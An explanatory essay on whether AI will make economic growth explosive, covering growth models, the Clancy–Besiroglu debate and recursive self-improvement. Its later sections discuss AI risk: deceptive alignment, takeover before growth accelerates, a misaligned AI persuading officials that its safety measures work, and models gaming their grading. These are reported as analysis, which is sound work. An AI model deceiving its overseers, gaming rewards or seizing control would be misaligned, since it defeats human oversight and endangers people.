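| 3 | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 11.3% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 16.6% | 24.7% |

Delay therefore makes a tenfold rise in income by 2041 harder to believe, but anyone who still believes in it must expect even faster growth in the 2030s.

Moll and Imas grant that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, because automation replaces scarce labour with capital that firms can keep accumulating. They argue that such models rest on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

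- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, and not on work that machines can't fully take over.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The first assumption concerns delay, and the second is the cost disease again. Coyle's essay is relevant to the third. She complains that most economic studies of AI examine how much it will raise productivity, and few examine what the extra productivity will be for.

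A list of conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five had a 70% chance and they were independent, all of them would hold about 17% of the time. The joint probability should be higher because the conditions aren't independent. For example, AI that could automate most of the economy quickly would probably automate research too.

The fourth assumption includes cyberattacks as a reason to expect slower growth. People who expect slow growth may therefore not be discounting the danger, since their forecast can rest partly on the belief that AI will do serious harm.

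Moll had already put money on his view. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is over whether American real GDP per person will, in any quarter through the end of 2033, be at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from that peak excludes rebounds from recessions. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds the fast side needs only a probability above 20% to expect a profit, so its members may well think they will probably lose. The bet is also narrower than the essay's claim, since Moll would win if growth peaked at 12% in 2032, even though the essay would be wrong.

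Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) responded to the wager with "Wow!" The economics blogger Noah Smith reported that the pot had reached $425,000 by September. Imas had joined Moll, and his Google DeepMind colleague Samuel Albanie had raised his stake on the other side. In *Roundup #88*, Smith (2026) observes that the people betting on fast growth are mostly AI researchers and their opponents mostly economists, and that 15% is extreme even compared with AI experts' forecasts. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *'Not So Fast' in AI*, takes the essay's arithmetic as a warning against euphoria and thinks AI products are arriving more slowly than either the builders or the people who fear AI claim.

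### Capability, investment and productivity in 2026

AI has advanced rapidly in recent years. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR estimates that this length doubles about every seven months, and possibly every three months for models released after 2024 (Windows on Theory, *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, 2025). Those rates mean roughly a threefold or a sixteenfold increase each year.

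The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is growth of about 1.1% over the three months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, calculates that productivity growth has averaged the same 2.1% since the end of 2019, so the latest year shows no acceleration.

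The GDP figure partly reflects the construction of data centres, which counts as output whether or not anyone uses them. Suppose yearly spending on them rises from $500 billion to $800 billion in an economy of $30 trillion. The extra $300 billion adds one percentage point to growth that year, minus the share spent on imported chips. If spending stays at $800 billion, it adds nothing to growth the year after. Yglesias also points out that the resources now going to AI would otherwise be used elsewhere, so AI's true contribution to growth is smaller than the measured one.

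A building boom reflects expected future use and is little evidence of present use. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) reports that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify a trillion dollars of spending. If the expected use doesn't come, the investment will stop adding to growth, but the technology will remain. Cowen notes in *The Free Press* that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash.

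The effect of using AI should appear in productivity, and economists disagree about whether it has. Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI still affects the American economy mainly through demand, as data centres push up prices and employment. He thinks its use may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, which would be around a thirtieth of the 14% or so that productivity rose over the period. In the same article, the INSEAD economist Ilian Mihov says that the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity (TFP), and that TFP has fallen on the 2026 data. But statisticians calculate TFP by subtracting the growth of capital, so data centres that firms have built but don't yet use productively pull it down. Mihov's numbers would therefore be much the same whether AI was failing or firms were still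 preparing to use it.

Furman describes that preparation as a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises. He says some firms have hired people to experiment with AI but have no results yet, most have hardly started, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. He expects productivity growth to settle at about 2.5%, up from 1.5%, and rules out the 10% growth that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

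The gap between capability and productivity is good evidence against the view that better models would lift growth almost immediately, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s. Cowen, Moll and Albanie could all have expected a figure near 2% for 2026. An observer of American factories in 1895 would likewise have seen little effect from electricity. The most recent breakthroughs also came after the third quarter ended, so that quarter's figures could not reflect them, and a proof has no obvious buyer. Even in programming, where AI is strongest, Smith told Delphina that coding agents are too new for anyone to know how much extra revenue they bring in per hour worked.

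### How fast AI is spreading

The best reason to expect a shorter lag this time is how fast customers are buying AI. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, interviewed in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, estimates that AI revenue reached an annual rate of $175 billion in June 2026. He says it is growing about three times as fast as revenue did in the internet, mobile and cloud booms. Price cuts can also increase use. Parekh reports that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, use of one of the company's models rose tenfold after it cut the price. Most offices also already have the computers and connections that AI needs, whereas electrification required wires and new motors.

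AI revenue is still small relative to the economy. Azhar's $175 billion is about 0.15% of world output, although it would reach 4% in three years if it tripled each year. Revenue also measures adoption rather than reorganisation, which was the slow part of electrification. Factory owners bought electric motors long before they rebuilt their factories around them. Furman says most firms have yet to use AI on any real scale.

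## How AI could make growth explosive

The arguments for slow growth assume that people will keep doing some essential part of the work. If AI could do nearly all the work, the theory economists use to explain a century of steady 2% growth implies that growth should speed up, perhaps enormously.

### When output can buy workers

An economy can use part of its output to make more machines and buildings, but not more people. If it doubles its machines and keeps the same workforce, output falls well short of doubling because nobody is free to run the extra machines. Each round of investment adds less than the one before, and growth from investment alone eventually stops.

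AI that could replace workers would change this, because a firm could expand its workforce by buying chips and electricity. More output would pay for more AI workers, which would produce more output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes full automation of production as a state in which machines can replicate themselves.

Ideas strengthen the effect. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can double its output by copying every workplace. If some of the extra workers do research, output more than doubles, because any number of people can use an idea at once and the discoveries make every workplace more productive. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which weakens the effect.

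Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out which effect is stronger. In simplified form, their model has two equations:

Y = A × K^d

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ / A^φ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K stands for all the inputs that output can buy, including AI workers once they exist. The exponent *d* is the percentage by which output rises when those inputs rise by 1%. In the idea-production equation, I is spending on research. The exponent λ measures how much extra spending speeds up discovery, and it falls below one when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

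Suppose output doubles and the economy keeps investing the same shares of it. K eventually doubles too, which multiplies output by 2^d. Research spending also doubles, so technology advances faster until A has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/φ), when the greater difficulty of finding ideas cancels the extra spending. If *r* stands for λ/φ, the two effects together multiply output by 2^(r + d). Growth speeds up if this is more than the doubling that paid for it, which requires:

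r + d > 1

If the sum is exactly one, growth continues at a constant rate. If it is less than one, growth fades unless an outside factor, such as a rising population, sustains it.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy put *r* at about 0.32, so *d* has to exceed 0.68 for growth to keep accelerating. Machines and buildings alone give a *d* of about 0.3, for a sum of 0.62, and a doubling of output then leads to a further rise of only 54%. If AI replaces labour completely, *d* rises to about 1, and a doubling leads to a further rise of about 150%. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, until the model's output becomes infinite on a particular date. That is impossible in a real economy, so some limit outside the model, such as land or energy, must slow growth first.

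The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on the initial growth rate. With *d* and λ both equal to 1, the growth rate rises by only 18% each time output doubles. An economy starting at 2% growth would take about 185 years to reach 20%, while one starting at 15% would take about seven. Explosive growth this century therefore also requires a large jump in the growth rate when AI workers arrive.

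### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

The first of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth is increasing returns. In the second, they assume that technology stops improving and ask how fast an economy could grow just by building AI workers and equipment for them. They estimated that the computing needed to match one human worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy could then grow 30% a year by investing 20% of its output, a share that Western countries have often saved.

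The result depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. The $15,000 price rests on a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the true number were ten times higher, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow 30% a year, although falling chip prices would gradually reduce that share. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out robots, which they say cost about $100,000 each for tasks such as spot welding. If every AI worker needed one, the required investment would be 83% of output.

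Their third argument is that even a one-time gain from automation could be explosive if it came quickly. They use a version of the weak-link model in which displaced workers and equipment move to the tasks AI can't do. If 10% of tasks remain and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Spread over 17 years, this would be growth of about 31% a year. They trust this argument least, partly because it assumes almost unlimited machine work on the automated tasks. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

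Erdil and Besiroglu then rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. They put five of them at 10% to 33%: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation of the hardest tasks, AI that is too unreliable or misaligned to deploy widely, and statistics that miss the growth. They put the other four at 1% to 10%, which are research proving harder than expected, people insisting on human providers, the failure of earlier technologies to accelerate growth, and physical limits.

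On regulation, they cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers frequently got both out between the 1780s and the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology from others, but weaker evidence about rules that keep AI out of a country's own hospitals and courts, which Dourado and Cowen worry about more.

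Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do nearly all tasks, the chance of explosive growth, meaning growth above 30% in some year this century, is about even, and that a probability below 20% is unreasonably low. Their ratings of the individual objections, taken separately, suggest less than an even chance. If each of the five more serious objections had a 20% chance of succeeding, each of the others had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the probability of explosive growth would be 27%. They reject independence because they think very capable AI would find ways around many bottlenecks at once. Their estimate of even odds therefore depends partly on how much they think extra intelligence can achieve.

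### The Clancy and Besiroglu debate

Clancy and Besiroglu began their debate with history. Besiroglu pointed out that farming and then industry had each brought much faster growth, and that China and South Korea had grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer countries. Clancy agreed that these precedents gave explosive growth some chance. But he noted that none of them came from a sudden supply of intelligence, and that electricity, modern chemistry and computers barely show on a chart of American growth.

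Besiroglu answered that none of those technologies could replace people in general, so population growth still set the limit. Clancy accepted this as a fair account of the models and agreed that AI's ability to produce ideas is one reason explosive growth is possible. He then described a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which inventors have to complete every task on a long list. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the displaced workers move to the rest, but each task needs 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

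Besiroglu thought partial automation would be enough for explosive growth. If AI did 75% of all tasks, he argued, a tenfold increase in digital workers could have the same effect as doubling every human input. Explosive growth would fail to occur only if about a quarter of all tasks could not be automated, or if automation took about a century. The tenfold figure depends on how easily one task can replace another. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, no number of digital workers could double output unless displaced people moved to the remaining tasks. If they did, output could rise about sevenfold.

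Clancy replied that dockyards and assembly lines had already gone through this kind of automation. Firms could build as many machines as they wanted, and rising wages gave them a strong incentive to automate the remaining jobs, yet growth stayed steady. Besiroglu conceded that explosive growth most likely needs accelerating or full automation. He still expected it, because AI could take over many tasks at once and investment could expand computing far faster than any workforce could grow. Clancy observed that a 100-million-fold rise in the computing used for AI over the previous decade had not raised growth.

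Clancy and Besiroglu then argued about pace. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Where training data are scarce, for example, an AI might have to learn a job as slowly as an apprentice does. Rival advertisers might all use AI and cancel out each other's efforts. Besiroglu granted that regulation could plausibly hold growth near its historical rate, but he thought money and intelligence would overcome most delays. Engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of testing one a year. A scarce material would be a bottleneck only if it was vital and had no substitute, and if nobody could increase its supply tenfold.

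Clancy answered that no single bottleneck has to be decisive, since different ones would hold back different industries, and that Besiroglu's remedies were speculative. Besiroglu ended by putting the probability between 25% and 75%, above Clancy's upper bound of 20%. They still disagreed about whether AI would remove bottlenecks faster than the remaining ones came to dominate the economy.

### Feedback loops inside AI research

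AI could also accelerate its own development without much effect on the rest of the economy. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. As with growth in general, each improvement may make the next one harder to find.

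*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. A 1% improvement in algorithms affects the pace of further discovery directly, by opening up new ideas or using up existing ones, and indirectly, by making AI better at research. If the two effects together raise the pace of discovery by more than 1%, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers and chips.

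Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if one extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and the engineers probably overestimated their productivity gain, so Cunningham and colleagues infer that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and they see signs that the gain per point is rising.

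The return could also fall. If AI can run experiments but can't judge which are worth running, progress will depend on a limited supply of human researchers. Experiments also need chips, and in 2024 they took about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development. Some better algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a fixed supply of computing may limit their value. Data may matter just as much, since some of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data. Revenue from AI could ease some of these shortages by paying for more chips and data.

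Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds both chips and human researchers fixed and finds that an explosion then requires fast growth in both the share of research tasks AI can do and the work it gets from each chip. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more of them. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. From recent trends, he estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, while an explosion requires just over two. The share of tasks appears to be growing well above the required rate. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His model also omits the need for chips to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

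The number of AI researchers who can usefully work at the same time may be limited. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard assumption that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Its author thinks automated research would probably still produce a technological explosion, only later.

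Even if the loop works, GDP growth might barely change. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that AI will first accelerate in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at messier jobs. The combination of the autumn 2026 proofs and ordinary productivity growth fits that view, but slow adoption would produce the same pattern.

### From AI research to the whole economy

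Hardware feedback loops seem more likely than software alone to sustain accelerating AI progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance at about 50% for better software by itself, about 65% for the loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80% for the loop in which AI expands chip production.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add loops of this kind to a model of the wider economy. Advances in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, where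 the model's output becomes infinite.

Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. In a weak-links model with an elasticity of 0.5, each halving of the share of tasks that need people quadruples the most an economy can produce, provided displaced people move to the remaining human tasks. That maximum can therefore keep rising quickly even if people always have something essential to do, as long as their share of the tasks keeps shrinking.

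### The range of growth forecasts

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic's economists (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) present three scenarios for the effects of different speeds of automation by 2030, without assigning them probabilities. AI affects 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. Their starting estimates imply that AI affected about 1.4% of tasks in mid-2026, so the extreme scenario requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. In that scenario, AI also more than doubles productivity on the affected tasks, and unemployment among office and professional workers reaches 17.9%.

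| Source | Yearly growth | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.07 points extra | Over ten years |
| Cowen | 2.5% | Up from about 2% without AI |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% | Year to January 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% | Year to January 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% | Year to January 2030 |
| Moll and Imas | 4% to 5% | Baseline for the next 10 to 15 years |
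| Clancy | 10% to 20% chance of at least 20% | For a decade, if AI can do most or all tasks |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of more than 30% | In some year by 2100, if AI can do nearly all tasks |

Some of these numbers are compatible. Someone could expect 2.5% growth in 2030 and still give even odds of 30% growth later in the century if AI learns to do nearly all human work.

Anton Korinek co-wrote both the Anthropic scenarios and the simulation that reaches a singularity in six years, so the gap between them comes from their assumptions. The Anthropic model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, and it stops at 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity. Nearly all the 15.4% growth comes from AI taking over existing office and professional work, so growth would fall back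 if that process stopped. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment.

### How long essential tasks stay human

A sceptic and an optimist can get their forecasts from the same formula. The table uses the weak-link model with an elasticity of 0.5. It assumes that machines do the automated tasks at almost no cost, that displaced workers move to the other tasks, and that nothing else improves.

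| Share of tasks that stays human | Total rise in output | Yearly growth if automation takes 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 10% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 16-fold | 20% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 100-fold | 36% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 400-fold | 49% | 13% | 6.2% |

Even if people kept a quarter of tasks forever, the economy could grow 20% a year for 15 years, so the optimists' case doesn't depend on AI doing everything. Sceptics can argue that automation will be slow, without naming a task that AI will never do. If AI took a century to take over 95% of tasks, growth would average only about 6% a year. Lowering the elasticity to 0.3 also helps the sceptics, because it cuts the 15-year average in the first scenario from 20% to 14%.

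Clancy's example of steady growth also fits this formula. If the human share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year, output grows by about 2% a year. For output to grow by 20% a year, the human share has to shrink by almost 9% a year. Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity. Anthropic's economists caution that other economic shocks could hide the early signs, and that their scenarios diverge sharply only towards 2030.

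## Whether slow growth implies low risk

A growth forecast does not include an estimate of danger. Someone who expects AI to raise growth to 2.5% and concludes that it is fairly safe must also be assuming something about how AI causes harm. They usually assume that harm, like output, comes from widespread use, so slow adoption would delay both.

### Why slow adoption might make AI safer

The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise from its deployment rather than its development, so the slow steps between a new capability and its everyday use give people several chances to catch problems.

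Slow deployment leaves time to find faults while few people depend on a system. People also won't give AI important jobs until they trust it with minor ones. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that self-driving cars have followed this pattern, with Cruise falling behind its rival Waymo largely because regulators revoked its licence.

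Gradual adoption might also keep power spread among many people and organisations, and give institutions time to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan call the capacity to absorb and adapt to harm "resilience". An AI model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so they would rely on spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. They think many of the same defences would work against misaligned AI, which acts against the intentions of its developer or user.

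James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, makes a version of this argument in *Superintelligence soon* (July 2026), a response to the AI 2040 scenario. AI 2040 comes from the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It continues the group's AI 2027, in which America and China race to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. In one ending of AI 2027, the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. Pethokoukis borrows the legal maxim that jurors may disregard everything a witness says if he lies about one important fact, and argues that readers can likewise dismiss a whole scenario if a key premise is plainly absurd. He thinks AI 2040's economic argument "isn't great" even for people who accept the technological one, so he doubts the rest of the scenario and its policy recommendations. A week later, in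 *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (2026), he described a split between San Francisco optimists who expect a sudden break and East Coast sceptics who see the early stages of a build-out.

Slow growth would undermine only the arguments for AI risk that assume fast growth. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, explains that the most important adopters in the AI 2027 scenario are AI companies, the government and the military. All three could adopt AI quickly without an economic boom.

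The risk of extinction depends more on economics. An AI that wanted to survive without people would need machines to run power stations and chip factories. While that work still needs humans, killing them would also doom the AI, so the weak links that limit growth would give humanity some protection against extinction. They wouldn't protect people from an AI that took control and kept them working, or from one that didn't care about its own survival.

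### An economic argument and a safety argument

Some readers of Kapoor and Narayanan infer safety from slow growth more directly than the two do themselves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. The economic argument is that better models won't remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving it the right aims.

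*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) further separates the speed of growth from the level of risk. It bases its forecast for jobs on slow diffusion, but its view of misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. It notes that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. The 2026 piece responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who grants in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that average GDP growth fits the slow-diffusion account but still fears AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

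### Whether slow adopters set the pace

Extra time helps only if cautious adopters determine how quickly AI is adopted. The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive adopters will. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. xAI took it down briefly, and millions of people kept using it afterwards.

Figures on medicine seem to support both sides. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures cover different uses, and neither measures how often doctors follow a chatbot's advice without checking it, which matters more for safety.

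Trials in minor jobs are good at exposing incompetence. If an AI completes 3,000 routine tasks without a serious failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails seriously on fewer than about one in a thousand. That calculation assumes that the AI will behave the same way on later tasks, which would be false if it behaved well only while it was weak or being tested. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. The AI Futures Project expects these methods to work on AI of roughly human ability but to fail on anything much more capable. Slow deployment would give researchers more time to find out who is right, but it wouldn't make the methods more effective.

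Slow adoption doesn't necessarily spread power, either. A few companies build the most capable models, and if everyone else adopts them slowly, those companies keep their advantage for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan hope policy will disperse power. They want governments to promote competition, partly by allowing developers to release open models, though they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

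Institutions that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to defend themselves against it. Cowen's example of a slow institution was a university faculty senate, and universities also have to keep their computers secure. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They also admit that the American government is bad at the ordinary policymaking their strategy requires. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures both camps supported, such as transparency rules and audits.

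### Attacks need only a few users

The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026 shows how quickly harmful uses of AI can spread. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. AI probably played a part in many of the October breaches. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's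 *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

These attacks did not require explosive growth, or even much use of AI by most firms. But they also support Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The harm also fell far short of a catastrophe.

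Growth depends on what the average firm does with AI, but one person can be enough for an attack. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a biological weapon, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI doubles each person's odds, that chance rises to about 18%, with no effect on GDP until someone succeeds. Biological attacks also have bottlenecks, such as the need for materials, equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders for synthetic biology. But these bottlenecks differ from the ones that limit GDP, so we can't infer from a forecast of slow growth how well they will prevent attacks.

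Weak links can even increase the danger. Jones, whose work gives some of the best reasons to expect gradual growth, warns that damage to a single link can do great harm, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system. Under the weak-link formula, losing most of a task's output hurts much more than a proportional gain helps. For a task that makes up 5% of costs, the table compares a tenfold increase in the task's output with an attack that cuts it to a tenth.

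| Elasticity of substitution | Total output if the task expands tenfold | Total output if an attack cuts the task to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 5% | Down 31% |
| 0.3 | Up 2% | Down 65% |

Losses from sabotage would last only until people repaired the damage or found a way around it. But if growth will be slow because tasks are poor substitutes for one another, sabotage could be very expensive for the same reason.

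### A takeover before growth accelerates

An AI takeover might also come before any boom, as Kokotajlo argued in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He was responding partly to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world GDP doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be close to explosive growth, because doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At Cowen's 2.5%, output would take 28 years to double, which is too slow to count as a takeoff by this measure. Economists and AI researchers can therefore both say they expect slow change while forecasting growth rates that differ almost eightfold.

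Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. Advances in capability could cause both that loss and faster growth, but the two might require different AI skills and follow after different delays. He argues that anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why the skills and delays should match.

AI might become dangerous before it speeds up growth because it could be too expensive for wide use. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers but could still be the power behind a political faction. In another, a human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, which is 200 times a wage of $50. If the price halved every year, the AI would take nearly eight years to become as cheap as that worker. If it fell tenfold every year,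 it would take a little over two years, so this argument is weaker if prices fall quickly.

Regulation could also keep growth low while capability rises. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, argues that governments could keep AI out of housing and medicine, and that very strong systems might then exist without making everyone rich.

A takeover might not need much force. Kokotajlo suggests that a misaligned AI could persuade officials that its safety measures worked and that its critics were paranoid. Since many prominent people would already be saying so, the AI would only have to support them.

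Kokotajlo cites European expansion as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy. The expansion took two centuries, so it shows that power can shift without fast growth, but not that it can shift suddenly. Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico in about two years is better evidence of speed, though he had a lot of help from local allies and smallpox.

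Critics can reply that AI has many more ways to be useful than to seize power, so growth should accelerate somewhat first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require AI to automate about 30% of human tasks, and he thinks AI might by then already be able to push the world past the point of no return. He accepts that growth could also accelerate before that point, and claims only that GDP is an unreliable warning sign.

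The AI-assisted proofs of autumn 2026 have since confirmed part of his argument. They came while American productivity grew at its usual rate, so very advanced capabilities can arrive before faster growth. Growth figures can't show whether such systems could take over a country.

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he thought there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores, whether or not they help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano once used a four-year doubling of world output to define a slow takeoff. A doubling that began in November 2026 would end in late 2030, so a takeover by late 2029 would almost certainly come before it was complete.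 His warning is one expert's judgement, but he evidently doesn't find ordinary growth reassuring.

### What growth reveals about capability

Slow growth would suggest low risk if it were evidence that AI was weak, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely growth follows capability. Suppose extremely capable AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and explosive growth can't happen without it. If such AI, once it arrived, had a 90% chance of causing explosive growth by then, ordinary growth in 2035 would lower the probability that it had arrived from 50% to 9%. If slow institutions reduced the chance of explosive growth to 20%, the probability that such AI had arrived would fall only to 44%.

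Cowen expects brilliant AI models but slow economic growth, mostly because he thinks institutions will hold back capable AI. The better his reasons for thinking so, the less reassurance about risk he can take from slow growth. Acemoglu's low growth estimate might be more reassuring, to the extent that it reflects doubts about what AI can do.

Explosive growth would be strong evidence of very capable AI, and it would leave less time to correct mistakes. If people need three years to find and fix a fault, an economy growing at 2.5% a year expands by 8% before they finish. At 30% a year it more than doubles, and firms may build much of the new capacity around the faulty system. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that very rapid adoption could prevent regulators from intervening in time, so they want to keep tracking the rate of adoption.

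But whether AI becomes hostile or uncontrollable depends on how developers train it and how much power people give it, not on how fast the economy grows. Erdil and Besiroglu list misaligned AI among the things that could prevent explosive growth, because firms wouldn't deploy it widely. A long boom would then be some evidence that AI was doing what its owners wanted, unless it was hiding its aims.

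Kokotajlo describes a future in which growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year, and he still calls the takeoff slow. In that scenario, many smaller failures alarm people before the point of no return, and by then several groups have different kinds of powerful AI. He cares more about those conditions than about GDP.

### What the two camps agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two teams published in November 2025, lists eleven points on which they agree. It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

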